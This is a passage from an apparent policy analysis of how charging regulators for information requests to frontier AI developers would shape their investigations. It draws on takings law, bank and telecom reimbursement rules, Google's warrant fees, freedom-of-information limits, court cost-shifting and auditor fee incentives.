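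Niskanen expected agencies to be "very cost conscious" when they are new or face cost increases from outside, but thought older ones "couldn't care less". UK AISI dates from 2023 and New York's oversight office is newer, so if he is right, a charge would affect them strongly. The ideal numbers in the table are right only if the legislature values investigations correctly. If it undervalues the prevention of rare disasters, the high-cost agency may not be investigating too much even when requests are free.

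Research on compensation for land that governments take for public projects offers another theory, about which costs officials notice. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that full compensation can be wasteful, because it gives owners less reason to consider that the government may soon need their land. They made an exception for governments with a "fiscal illusion", whose officials count a cost only if the government pays it. Such a government may make sensible decisions only if it has to pay compensation. Blume and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Compensation for Takings*, applied similar reasoning to regulation. Compensation would put more of the real cost of regulating on the regulator's own budget, which could change its decisions.

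An agency with this illusion would ignore the developer's costs until it had to pay them. It would also make developers do work that it could do more cheaply itself. Suppose its own analyst could extract figures from raw logs for $50,000, while the developer would spend $150,000 preparing them. If requests are free, the agency saves $50,000 by asking the developer, but the work costs $100,000 more overall. *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?* (Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky, 2015) quotes Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, who made the same point about land. He argued that a government that could take land for free would use it in place of inputs that cost society less but cost the government more.

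Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky tested the theory in Tel Aviv. Israeli law let local governments take up to 40% of a plot for roads, parks and similar uses without paying, and charged them only for the part above 40%. Officials who watched their budgets should therefore often have stopped just short of 40%. But of 3,140 takings between 1990 and 2014, only 3% took between 35% and 45% of the plot, while nearly half took the whole plot. In 2001 Israel's Supreme Court ended the 40% discount for whole plots, so that taking 99% of a plot cost 59% of its value and taking all of it cost 100%, yet the share of whole-plot takings went up.

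This is fairly strong evidence that price wasn't these officials' main concern. The finding may not apply well to information requests, since a road needs a particular strip of land while an agency can often shorten a list of questions. If it does apply, regulators are less likely to split their requests to stay below a threshold, but the threshold is also less likely to restrain them.

In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the law professor Daryl Levinson doubted that governments respond to money as companies do, and argued that officials respond to political gains and losses. A payment from the treasury therefore matters to them only if it loses them support. Suppose a town of 100 taxpayers considers a rule that would cost one landowner $1,000. If the town has to compensate the landowner, each taxpayer pays $10. If the rule is worth $11 to 51 of them and $1 to the other 49, the majority will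 still vote for it, even though it is worth only $610 in total.

This argument implies that reimbursing developers for information requests might lead officials to ask for more. A developer that bears its own costs has a reason to complain to ministers and legislators, as industry groups did over the US Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports. Officials feel that pressure even though no money leaves their budget. Reimbursement would remove much of the complaint and spread the cost over millions of taxpayers who would hardly notice it.

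Levinson also objected to charging governments for the harm they do without crediting them for the good. If officials do respond to money, charging their agency for requests could make them too cautious about asking for information.

These theories differ on whether officials mind paying. But a large enough bill will stop a request either way, because the agency can't spend money it doesn't have. A company can borrow to pay for a profitable investment, but US law bars federal agencies from committing more money than Congress has given them.

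### An agency with $2 million left

Suppose an agency has $2 million left for the year after paying its staff. It could pay a developer $1.5 million for information that has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $400 million of harm, which would avert $20 million of expected harm. Spending the same money on routine inspections next year would avert only $3 million.

Suppose the agency could instead pay $1.5 million for an archive of old test logs that would avert $200,000 of expected harm. It should pay for the information and never for the archive.

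| What happens to the money | What the agency gives up by paying | Pays for the information? | Would pay for the archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps what it doesn't spend | Next year's inspections | Yes, if it counts enough of the benefit | No |
| Unspent money expires this week | Nothing | Yes | Yes, if nothing better is available |
| A separate fund pays | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The developer refunds the bill if the agency finds a violation | Next year's inspections, unless it gets the refund | Probably | Only if a violation is very likely |

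If the agency keeps unspent money, its officials have to choose between spending it on the information and saving it for next year's inspections. They will choose the inspections if they count the full value of those but less than 15% of the information's value. That is a realistic danger, because an agency can show the legislature inspection reports but can't show it the accidents that the information prevented. Still, letting the agency keep unspent money is the only arrangement that reliably stops it from paying for the archive.

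A charge has almost no effect on a public body whose money is about to expire. Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) found that US federal spending on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that year-end information technology projects had much lower quality ratings. A US regulator with an expiring budget might therefore turn down a good request in March, to save money for emergencies, and pay for a poor one in late September.

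Letting agencies keep unspent money seems to reduce wasteful year-end spending. In the 2013 version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney report that the one federal agency that could carry over unused technology funds had no year-end rush or drop in quality. They estimate that allowing carryover could raise the benefit from spending by up to 13%. According to Chicago Booth, they also warn that Congress would have to let agencies keep the savings and not cut later budgets to match. Otherwise, a regulator that saved $1.5 million by keeping its questions narrow could still lose the money.

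If a separate fund pays, the agency gets the information and keeps its $2 million. But it will also request the archive, as it would if the developer paid. The developer loses its reason to answer cheaply, so neither side has much interest in keeping the cost down. The fund's managers could refuse to pay for the archive, but they would have to judge how useful it was, and avoiding that judgment is one of the main reasons to use a price.

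If the agency can recover the bill after finding a violation, its decision depends on how likely a violation is. If the chance is 60%, the agency expects to lose 40% of the value of next year's inspections, or $1.2 million, which is much less than the $20 million of safety it would gain. But a dangerous flaw may not violate any rule, in which case the agency recovers nothing.

The same right of recovery can also make a wasteful request attractive. If the archive had a 95% chance of revealing a paperwork violation, the expected sacrifice would fall to $150,000, less than the archive's $200,000 value, so the agency would request the archive. The agency therefore has a reason to pursue companies that have probably broken a rule, even if others are more dangerous. It also needs the $1.5 million up front, and a court case could delay the refund for years.

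The discussion so far assumes that the agency knows how large the bill will be. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are risk averse, so the prospect of one large compensation payment may deter them from useful actions. Serkin would therefore reduce the compensation they owe. For information requests, this would mean reimbursing only part of the developer's cost, or giving the agency a firm quote before it commits to a request.

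Charging for information can also make use of what the agency knows. Stephenson (2008), in *The Price of Public Action*, argues that courts can often protect constitutional rights by making doubtful policies harder for the government to enact. A government that knows more than the court about a policy's value will then persist only if it thinks the policy is worth the added difficulty. A charge for information works the same way if the agency can afford it. If the agency had only $1 million left, it would have to drop both the information and the archive, and no one could tell from its decision what either was worth.

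### When a developer's costs use up the budget

A charge can protect the developers that are most expensive to investigate. Suppose a small developer can answer a set of questions for $300,000, while a large one needs $1.5 million because it has more systems to search, better-paid staff and stricter security. With $2 million, the agency can question six small developers or one large one. If it cares about the number of investigations it completes, it will choose the small ones, even if the large developer has a more dangerous model.

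The large developer can also benefit from raising the cost of examining it. If the agency pays the full cost, extra legal review that raises the bill from $1.5 million to $2 million leaves the agency no money for follow-up questions and costs the developer nothing.

Splitting the bill makes it more expensive for a developer to use up an agency's budget by letting costs grow, but the tactic may still be worthwhile. Suppose each side pays half of a $3 million answer, which leaves the agency with $500,000. If the developer lets the cost grow by $1 million, each side pays another $500,000 and the agency has nothing left for follow-up questions. The EU AI Act limits fines for developers of general-purpose models to 3% of turnover, so a company with $5 billion in turnover could be fined up to $150 million. If follow-up questions had a 10% chance of leading to that fine, the developer would have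 spent $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $15 million.

The agency may run out of money even if the developer acts in good faith. METR's investigators found the faked transcript entries only on their third visit to OpenAI. An agency that had spent its budget on the first two sets of data would have missed them. Spending that much on one developer would also benefit other developers, because the agency would have less money left to question them.

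A law could reduce this problem by capping what the agency owes any one developer in a year and requiring the developer to keep answering after the cap is reached. With a threshold as well, the developer would pay for the first part of a large investigation, the agency for the middle and the developer for the rest. Once the agency reached the cap, it would have no financial reason to keep its questions narrow. But for a safety regulator, sometimes asking for too much is probably better than having to stop halfway through an investigation.

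Reimbursements also leave less money for salaries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people a public body would need to audit advanced AI, based on the staff of other regulators scaled to a US AI industry worth $25 billion. The body would need 600 to 900 people to match aviation oversight, 100 to 200 to match medical devices, and fewer than 30 to match securities, where the public body is less directly involved in audits.

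Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, partly because an industry's size may not match its need for audits. The AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024, so scaling by its current size would give much higher numbers, even though the auditing work may not have grown as much.

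Suppose an agency employs 300 people at $200,000 each, or $60 million a year. Ten bills of $1.5 million each would cost as much as 75 employees, a quarter of its staff. The agency would also need people to study what it had bought, and a dozen auditors working for three months would cost another $600,000. The need for staff limits how much an agency can usefully request, even when requests are free. A charge is therefore less necessary for an understaffed agency, and more harmful, because the agency would pay it with money it needs for hiring.

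Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep some spare capacity, or a list of approved outside experts, in case new models or risks suddenly create more work. Spare capacity is waste in Niskanen's model, but it may allow a safety regulator to take on an expensive investigation in a bad year.

### Where the money could come from

Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. The choice of funding affects who bears the total cost and who has a reason to hesitate before making another request, and these can be different parties.

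| Funding design | Who faces the cost of one more request | Who bears the total |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation, without reimbursement | The agency for its own work, the developer for answering | Taxpayers and the developers that have to answer |
| General taxation, with reimbursement | The agency, for both | Taxpayers |
| Hourly fees charged to the inspected firm | The inspected firm, for both | The inspected firms |
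| Industry levy, without reimbursement | The agency for its own work if its budget is fixed, the developer for answering | All developers that pay the levy, with more falling on those that have to answer |
| Reimbursement fund fed by a levy | The agency, if it can keep what it doesn't spend | All developers that pay the levy |

If the agency is funded from general taxation and has to reimburse developers, it must weigh their costs as well as its own. But a government that wanted to weaken AI regulation could do so without changing the law, by refusing to fund the reimbursements.

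Hourly fees charged to the developer keep inspections from using up the agency's budget. Suppose an inspection takes 1,000 hours of officials' time at $300 an hour, and the developer spends $400,000 answering questions. The developer pays $700,000 in total, and the agency can afford to inspect another company the next day. But one more question costs the agency nothing, and if it keeps the fees, a longer inspection brings in more money. Hourly fees therefore suit an agency that would otherwise ask too little, but they worsen the problem of overbroad requests.

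A levy spreads the agency's costs across the industry, as New York's assessments on large developers will do. Officials still have to choose between investigations if the legislature fixes the total in advance, but not if the levy automatically rises to cover whatever they spend. In either case, the developer that receives a request pays to answer it unless the law provides for reimbursement.

#### Returning the money while keeping the price

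A reimbursement fund fed by a levy can cover the cost of the agency's requests while still making it pay for each one. Suppose five developers each pay a levy of $2 million, and the agency receives the full $10 million at the start of the year on top of its ordinary budget. It must reimburse developers' reasonable costs from this money, but it can keep the rest for hiring or later investigations.

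If the year's requests cost $6 million to answer, the developers get $6 million back and the agency keeps $4 million, enough for 20 more staff. Another request costing $1.5 million would leave it with $2.5 million. The agency therefore bears the full cost of that request, even though the industry supplied the money. Taxpayers pay nothing, and the agency is worse off than under a developer-pays rule only if its requests cost more than $10 million.

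The fund also changes how developers share the cost. Each of the five pays a $2 million levy. A developer that spends $3 million answering requests is reimbursed in full, while one that receives no requests gets nothing back. This is reasonable if all five create similar risks, but less fair if one has caused most of the investigations. A law could charge that developer a higher levy after a serious violation.

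The annual payment must not depend on how much the agency spends, for the same reason that a court has to set Cooter and Rubinfeld's switching point without looking at the case's actual costs. Suppose each year's payment equaled the average of the previous three years' reimbursements. A dollar spent this year would add about 33 cents to the payment in each of the next three years. The agency would get the whole dollar back, so it would face no price apart from the delay. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the payment for several years at a time or tying it to the number of developers the law covers.

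The agency must also be able to spend leftover money on something its officials care about. If the money went back to the treasury, they would have little reason to save it, whichever theory of their motives is right. But if the agency can spend it on new staff, officials may ask too few questions so they can hire more people. Charging the agency for only half of each bill would weaken that temptation, but the developer would still have to pay the other half.

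A year with several serious incidents could exhaust even a $10 million payment. The fund could keep a separate reserve for such incidents and let an independent official release money from it after an incident that developers have to report. The agency could then investigate an emergency without giving up any staff, and the official would only have to confirm that the incident was real.

Several governments could also share the cost of one investigation. Serkin proposes payments between local governments so that each one takes account of the good and harm it does to its neighbors. Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so an investigation that the European Commission pays for may protect Americans too. If three governments benefited equally from a $1.5 million investigation, the other two could each pay the Commission $500,000. They would probably insist on seeing the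 results before paying, and the developer might object to giving its trade secrets to two more governments.

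## Evidence from fields where official demands already carry a price

Outside AI, governments have long had to decide who pays when someone demands information. Few researchers have measured how these arrangements affect the demands. The arrangements are still worth studying because officials, applicants and litigants have faced a price under them, and their drafters had to deal with padded bills, split requests and emergencies.

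| Regime | Who pays | Price or limit | Data on the number or breadth of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank customers' records | The federal agency that asks | $22 or $30 an hour, plus copying | No known study |
| US communications records | The government body that asks | Reasonable cost, or a company's own fee list | Google's worldwide counts |
| UK surveillance demands | The government, at least in part | An amount the minister sets | No known study |
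| EU e-evidence orders | Depends on the country that asks | Same as for domestic orders | Too new |
| UK "skilled person" reviews | The inspected firm | The expert's fee | No known study |
| US nuclear licensing | The applicant or licensee | $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025 | No known study |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | Audit fee, plus a levy of up to 0.05% of net income | No known study |
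| UK freedom of information | The public body, up to a limit | £450, or 18 hours, at most bodies | Individual refusals |
| Irish freedom of information, 2003–2014 | The applicant, in part | €15 per request | A fall of more than half |
| US civil lawsuits | The responder, unless a judge decides otherwise | Case by case | Counts of rulings, not of requests |

### Where the state pays

Since the late 1970s, US federal agencies that ask a bank for a customer's records have usually had to reimburse the bank. The rates are in the Federal Reserve's *Reimbursement for Providing Financial Records; Recordkeeping Requirements for Certain Financial Records* (1979), better known as Regulation S. The agency pays $22 an hour for clerical work, $30 an hour for computer specialists and managers, and 25 cents a page for photocopies. The bank has to send an itemized bill in 15-minute increments, and it can't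 charge for legal advice or for analyzing the material. A bank that needed 40 hours of specialist work and 10 hours of clerical work, and spent $5,000 on legal advice, would get back $1,420.

A price list like the one in Regulation S prevents most arguments about rates, but it can go out of date. The regulation calls for new hourly rates every three years from October 2012, based on official wage data, yet the schedule in the federal code in July 2026 still dated from 2009. At $30 an hour, a frontier developer would recover very little of what it pays an engineer.

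The bank gets no money until it has complied satisfactorily. Under such a rule, METR would not have had to pay for OpenAI's first, incomplete set of transcripts before the better one arrived. An agency that withdraws its demand still owes the bank for work already done, so it can't send a sweeping request, see how the bank reacts and cancel for free.

Regulation S also has a long list of exceptions, which matter more for AI. A bank gets nothing for records it gives to its own financial supervisor, for reports that federal law requires, or for an investigation directed at the bank itself. The government therefore pays a bank for help investigating its customers, but not for help investigating the bank. A police request for a suspect's chat history with a frontier developer's model resembles a customer investigation, while a regulator's inquiry into whether the model is dangerous resembles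 an investigation of the bank. So the bank rules are a poor precedent for reimbursing developers for safety oversight. They also don't discourage overbroad requests from supervisors, who pay nothing however much they ask for.

A similar law covers phone and internet companies. Section 2706 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which dates from 1986, requires a government body that obtains customers' messages or records to pay the costs that are "reasonably necessary" and directly incurred in finding and supplying them. These include the cost of any necessary disruption to the company's normal operations. This rule is broader than the one for banks, and it comes closest to covering the work an AI developer puts off while its engineers answer a request. If the two sides can't agree on the amount, a court sets it.

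Ordinary phone company records of calls and listings are free under section 2706, unless a court finds that a request is "unusually voluminous" or otherwise an undue burden. This saves both sides from checking small bills for routine requests. But the phone company has to persuade a judge before it gets paid, and because the rule sets no numerical threshold, it can't know in advance which requests will qualify.

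The UK government must contribute to what telecoms operators spend on complying with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British surveillance law. Under section 249, the minister decides how much, but the contribution "must never be nil", and the government can make payment conditional on an audit of the operator's claim. The act does not guarantee the full repayment that operators had wanted.

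Much of this cost arises before anyone requests information. In 2015 the government estimated that a new duty to store records of which internet services people connect to would cost about £174 million over ten years. A frontier developer that had to log everything its agents did, in case investigators wanted it later, would have the same kind of ongoing cost. A rule that reimbursed developers only for answering individual requests would not cover it.

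The EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, lets investigators in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. The provider can claim its costs from the investigators' country only if that country reimburses providers for similar domestic orders. The regulation has applied for less than four months, so it's too early to see whether countries that pay send fewer orders. In a few years there could be a rare chance to compare them with countries that don't pay, though countries differ in many other ways.

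### What followed Google's fees

The best available data on whether charging reduces official demands comes from Google. In January 2020 the company began charging US law enforcement and other government agencies for legal demands for user data, as Dance and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times*. The fees included $45 for a subpoena, $60 for a wiretap and $245 for a search warrant, according to Axios' *Google cashes in on law enforcement data requests* (2020). Some other technology companies had for years chosen not to charge, partly because fees are hard to enforce on a large scale and partly because they didn't want to seem to profit from searches.

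Several people predicted that the fees would reduce demand. Stanford CIS's *Have a Search Warrant for Data?* quotes Al Gidari, a lawyer who had represented Google for years, as saying that passing on the cost "deters from excessive surveillance". TechHQ's *Google is now charging $245 for data search warrants* reports that a senior prosecutor in Washington State worried that officers in small agencies would have to decide on warrants "based on their budgets". Other officials said at the time that it was too early to know.

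Google's *Global requests for user information* has half-yearly counts of requests and of the accounts they covered. The number of accounts per request is a rough measure of breadth. Added up by year, the counts look like this:

| Year | Requests worldwide | Change from the year before | Accounts per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 121,018 | +24% | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 165,889 | +37% | 2.1 |
| 2020 (fees begin) | 217,407 | +31% | 2.3 |
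| 2021 | 303,236 | +39% | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 367,011 | +21% | 2.3 |
| 2023 | 427,988 | +17% | 2.1 |

Growth was a little slower in 2020 and then picked up again. The average request covered slightly more accounts after the fees began. If police had become more selective, a larger share of requests might have produced some data. That share rose from 74% in late 2019 to 76% in 2020, but it had been rising since 2018, when it was 67%.

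These figures are a weak test, because they cover the whole world and the fees applied only in the US. TechHQ reports that Google received nearly 13,000 subpoenas and over 10,000 search warrants in the US in the first half of 2019, which together were about 29% of its worldwide total. If the fees had cut these by a tenth, the worldwide count would have fallen by less than 3%, which would be easy to miss when requests were growing by 30% a year. The pandemic also changed crime and police work in 2020. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, the count for late 2020 leaves out some matters Google received, so growth that year was probably a bit faster than the table shows. The figures make a collapse in US demand unlikely, but they are compatible with a modest drop or none.

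Geofence warrants, one of the broadest kinds of demand, are a more direct test of whether fees discourage breadth. Police use them to demand the location records of every device near a crime scene, which can include the devices of many people who had nothing to do with the crime. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, according to Criminal Legal News. The number therefore grew by 38% in 2020, the year the fees began. Police forces were still discovering the technique, and the number might have grown faster without a fee, but there is no sign that the fee stopped the growth.

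That isn't very surprising, given how small the fees were. At the volumes of early 2019, billing every subpoena and warrant would have brought in about $3 million in six months across all the agencies in the country. An officer who has spent several hours preparing a warrant and getting a judge to sign it is unlikely to drop it over $245. The reported fees were also flat per document. If a warrant costs $245 whether it covers one account or 50, adding accounts costs the police nothing, and combining several demands in one warrant saves money. A charge meant to narrow requests has to rise with the work they cause, as the hourly rates for banks do.

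### Where the firm pays

In other fields, the company pays for the outside expert who examines it as well as for its own work in answering official demands. The regulator pays for neither, so its own workload and internal rules have to be the main limits on what it demands.

British financial regulators can order a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator sets the scope. The firm pays whether it hires an expert approved by the regulator or the regulator appoints one and recovers the cost from the firm. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments would be similar, except that the bill doesn't settle who pays for them.

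A skilled person review lets a regulator look into far more than its own staff could handle. But because the firm pays, the regulator can save its own money by ordering work it could do more cheaply itself, as with free information requests. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators with this power, tells supervisors in its handbook to consider the cost and whether the firm would benefit from the work. This guidance may well restrain them, but its effect is difficult to measure because there has been no comparable period in which the regulator paid.

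The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills companies for the time its staff spend on reviewing applications and on inspections. In fiscal year 2025 it charged $318 an hour, so a 10,000-hour review would cost the applicant $3.18 million. Licensed companies also pay annual fees, which cover most of the costs that the commission can't bill to anyone in particular.

Congress fixes the commission's budget each year and requires fees to cover nearly all of it, which removes most of the incentive to run up hours. If inspectors bill more hours to one reactor, the annual fees for the others go down and the commission's budget stays the same. But the commission also saves no money by finishing early. Applicants have complained for years about slow, expensive reviews, and politicians have responded by changing the fees. A 2024 law led to a lower rate of $148 an hour for applicants with advanced reactor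 designs, which would reduce the bill for 10,000 hours to $1.48 million. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines for licensing decisions and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can recover.

A cap like that shifts the cost of any work beyond the limit to the agency. It could be useful for AI audits that developers pay for by the hour. But an agency that runs out of billable hours may approve something it hasn't finished checking.

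The commission's hourly fees can also be a small part of an applicant's total cost. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its application for design approval. At $318 an hour, that money would pay for almost 1.6 million hours of the commission's time. Some of it went on engineering NuScale would have needed anyway, and the company has an interest in making the process look expensive. Still, a law that controls only the regulator's fees could leave most of the compliance cost unaffected.

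The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for both their audits and their supervision. They must undergo an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. To set their annual supervisory fees, the European Commission estimates what its supervision will cost and divides the total among the companies, mainly according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

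A company with €10 billion in net income could owe at most €5 million. A company that makes a loss owes nothing, even if it has hundreds of millions of users and takes up a lot of the Commission's time. Meta complained that this leaves profitable companies paying a disproportionate share. The same formula would work badly for frontier AI, because a developer that spent more on chips than it earned would be exempt however capable its models were. New York's assessments on large developers would avoid this problem if the state based them on something other than profit.

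Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on September 10, 2025. The court ruled that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block, instead of setting it out in the individual fee decisions. The court did not object to charging a fee, and it kept the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error. A threshold for AI requests would also need a formula, and a company with a large bill would have good reason to check whether the right body had approved it.

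### Limits on freedom-of-information requests

UK freedom-of-information law also sets a threshold, though for requests from the public to the state. A public body must normally search its records for free, but section 12 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets it refuse a request if it estimates that the work would cost more than a fixed limit. For most bodies the limit is £450, with everyone's time counted at £25 an hour, which allows 18 hours of work. Inflation hasn't reduced those hours because both figures are fixed.

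If a request would take more than 18 hours of work, the body can offer to do the extra work for a fee, or it can refuse, and then the applicant has to ask for less. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, refused two requests about AI in this way in spring 2026.

The applicant in the first case asked Ofcom 13 questions about how it deals with companies that run generative AI systems. The questions covered all of Ofcom's requests and communications of certain kinds with any such company over two years. Ofcom objected in its reply of April 1, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that staff in several teams would have to go through a large volume of meetings, emails and other records. It suggested asking about one organization over a shorter period.

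The second applicant asked about Ofcom's own use of AI, including every tool, its supplier, the number of staff using it and the money spent. Ofcom replied on May 14, in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that the request would cover any program with AI built in, even if nobody used it mainly for the AI. It suggested asking about a particular tool or one area of its work.

Both suggestions would probably have greatly reduced the work of answering the requests. But neither letter gives an estimate in hours or the number of documents that staff would have to read. In May, Ofcom also mentioned the time needed to decide whether exemptions applied, a task that the letter doesn't list as counting toward the limit. The applicants could ask Ofcom for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, but at first they had to take the estimate on trust, as METR did with OpenAI's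 claim about the broader dataset.

An AI law shouldn't copy the right to refuse, because a developer could use an 18-hour limit to turn down almost any serious investigation. The developer would also know better than the regulator which questions to make expensive to answer. The rule against splitting requests is more useful. A UK public body can add together the cost of requests for similar information that it receives within 60 working days from the same person or from people acting together. That period is shorter than a rolling 12 months, but the rule also covers requests split between people.

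Ireland has the clearest evidence that a fee can reduce demand. In 2003 it began charging €15 for most freedom-of-information requests that weren't about the applicant's own records. The Information Commissioner reported in 2004 that total requests had fallen by more than half, and requests for non-personal information by about three quarters. The government also tightened the law in other ways in 2003, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. But requests rose sharply after Ireland abolished the application fee in 2014.

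The Irish fee was far below the cost of answering a request, and it was the same for narrow and broad requests. Journalists, whose requests often benefit many others, also made far fewer of them. So the fee probably discouraged some valuable requests along with the wasteful ones, which is the danger of charging people for requests that benefit the public more than themselves.

A €15 charge had a large effect in Ireland, but a $245 charge had no visible effect on the police. Irish applicants often paid out of their own pockets or had to persuade an editor to pay, and a journalist may send dozens of speculative requests, whereas a police officer spends public money on a case that is already open. A regulator investigating an AI developer is more like the police officer, so the Irish figures probably overstate how strongly it would respond to a small charge.

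### Cost-shifting in US courts

A 2006 federal court rule lets a party withhold electronic data that is not "reasonably accessible" unless the other side shows good cause. A judge who orders the party to hand over the data can attach conditions, including payment by the side requesting it. A 2015 amendment confirmed that judges can allocate expenses for any kind of discovery, but the committee that wrote it added that this should not become common practice.

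Neither change is a clean experiment, because judges had already shifted costs under their general powers. *The Shifting Sands of Cost Shifting* (Pardieck, 2021) traces how their approach developed. In the 1980s and 1990s, judges mostly refused to shift costs. In a 1995 case about drug prices, for example, the judge wouldn't make the plaintiffs pay for recovering old emails, because the expense came from the defendant's own choice of software. In 2002 a New York court introduced an eight-factor test, and judges who used it almost always made the requester pay. Another New York judge thought that test was biased and replaced it in 2003 with a seven-factor one, which became the most influential test and shaped the 2006 rule.

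In *Discovery Cost Shifting*, the lawyer John Vail counted 304 federal decisions that discussed cost-shifting from roughly the two decades before 2015, compared with nine from all earlier years. Pardieck examined 178 decisions and found that judges ordered some form of cost-shifting in 39% of them. Most discovery requests never reach a judge, so 39% is much higher than the share of all requests in which costs were shifted.

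Pardieck mainly finds that the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Some judges thought $35,000 was too much to spend on electronic discovery in a job discrimination case, while others approved ten times as much in cases of the same type. Some counted the cost of having lawyers review the documents, and others left it out. Judges also disagreed about whether only inaccessible data qualified and whether to consider the wealth of the requester's lawyers. In a 2012 case against a chain of gyms, the defendant estimated that the requested documents would cost almost $600,000. The judge decided, largely for reasons of fairness, that the plaintiffs should pay for the extensive discovery they wanted before the case had qualified as a class action.

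A regulator couldn't plan its budget under rules this vague. If it asked for material that cost $350,000 to produce, it might owe the full amount or nothing, and it would find out only after a hearing. Whether an agency narrowed its request would then depend on how cautious it was. This is a good reason to write a number into any threshold for AI, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

Judges have also split costs in ways that could be useful for AI. In *Carter v. Bridgepoint Education* (2015), the plaintiffs had to pay for searching and recovering data, and the defendant for producing what the search found. Pardieck would go further and give a requester who shares the cost some control over how the search is done. Under that rule, if METR had been paying for OpenAI's staff time, it could have helped choose the search terms from the start, instead of proposing a large dataset and waiting to hear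 what was feasible.

#### A requester that wasn't deterred

*Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) shows that even a large bill may not stop a requester. The case concerned a contract that barred Lawson from working for a competitor. To show how much the businesses overlapped, Lawson wanted Spirit, an aircraft parts maker, to search the files of 69 people and their assistants, using as many as 803 search terms, including "paint". Samples turned up few useful documents, so Lawson demanded that Spirit have software sort the whole collection by relevance.

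The judge warned Lawson three times that he might have to pay, but Lawson persisted, and the software found little of value. The judge then made him pay $754,029 for that part of the search. Spirit had to bear the cost of the samples, on which it had already spent about $150,000.

Under the usual theory, Lawson should have dropped the request after the first warning. He may have persisted partly because an investment company was funding his side of the case, much as a separate fund might pay an AI regulator's bills. He may also have doubted that the judge would make him pay, which was reasonable given how much judges disagree.

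One case can't show how requesters usually behave, and there appears to be no study of whether the 2006 or 2015 changes narrowed requests. In *Discovery Cost Shifting*, Alex Dahl, who represented a business-backed lawyers' group, claimed that requiring requesters to pay "will curb overbroad discovery" and do more than any other single reform to control its cost. Vail replied that he knew of no evidence for this. He also doubted that discovery is a serious problem in most lawsuits. A 2009 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, gives this doubt some support, since most of the lawyers surveyed, on both sides, thought discovery in their last case had produced about the right amount of information.

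### What differs for frontier AI

Frontier developers get far fewer official requests than Google or the banks. Anthropic reported no government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, when Google was receiving hundreds of thousands a year. Safety regulators have only recently begun to send questions about the models themselves, and the European Commission's first known round, in August 2026, went to about 30 companies. With so few examples, nobody could work out a fair standard price per request. An hourly rate for engineers' time is more realistic, since the hours each request takes will vary much more than the rate.

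Requests to frontier AI developers are also unusual and can be very expensive. The computing power for METR's investigation cost about $400,000, more than 1,600 times Google's $245 fee for a search warrant. Police forces may have ignored that fee because they could easily afford it, but an agency with $2 million left for the year couldn't ignore several bills of $400,000. Google's experience is therefore some evidence that small charges don't discourage public bodies, but it is little evidence about the effect of large ones.

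Skipping a request because of its price could also do much more harm in AI regulation than in policing. An officer who decides that a warrant isn't worth the fee may lose a case against one suspect, but a regulator that skips an expensive question about a frontier model could miss a flaw that affects millions of people. Google has said it won't ask for reimbursement in child safety investigations or life-threatening emergencies, which is a precedent for suspending the charge after a serious AI incident. But Google can usually tell from the demand that someone's life is in danger, whereas a regulator may not know how serious an AI incident was until it has read the logs it requested.

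The small number of requests will make any new rule hard to evaluate. Suppose an agency sends about 30 separate requests a year. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by five or six, so it would be hard to distinguish a 20% reduction caused by a charge, which is six requests, from ordinary variation. Measuring the hours developers spend on each request might reveal an effect sooner, especially if the charge made requests narrower but not rarer. Developers would need to start recording those hours before the charge took effect to provide a baseline.

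## Who pays the auditor, and how that affects the findings

Charging requesters for compliance costs affects how much they ask for, while an auditor's fee can affect what the auditor reports. If a developer spends $400,000 answering an auditor's questions, the money goes to its own engineers, lawyers and chips, and the auditor gains nothing by pleasing the company. But if the developer also chose the auditor and pays it a $400,000 fee, the auditor could lose next year's fee by reporting findings the company dislikes.

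A ban on payment that depends on the result, like the FRONTIER Act's rule for annual audits, doesn't solve this. It stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. Consider an auditor that has found a serious problem and could play it down. Let V be the profit it expects from future work for this developer, and p the drop in its chance of getting that work if it publishes the criticism. Let q be the chance that someone later discovers that it softened the report, and L what it would lose if that happened. Softening the report pays if

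pV > qL

With invented figures of V = $2 million, p = 40%, q = 5% and L = $6 million, publishing the criticism costs the auditor $800,000 in expected profit, while softening it costs $300,000. Many auditors would publish anyway, but Brundage and colleagues point out that bias toward a client can be unconscious, so a well-intentioned auditor may still give a paying company the benefit of the doubt too often.

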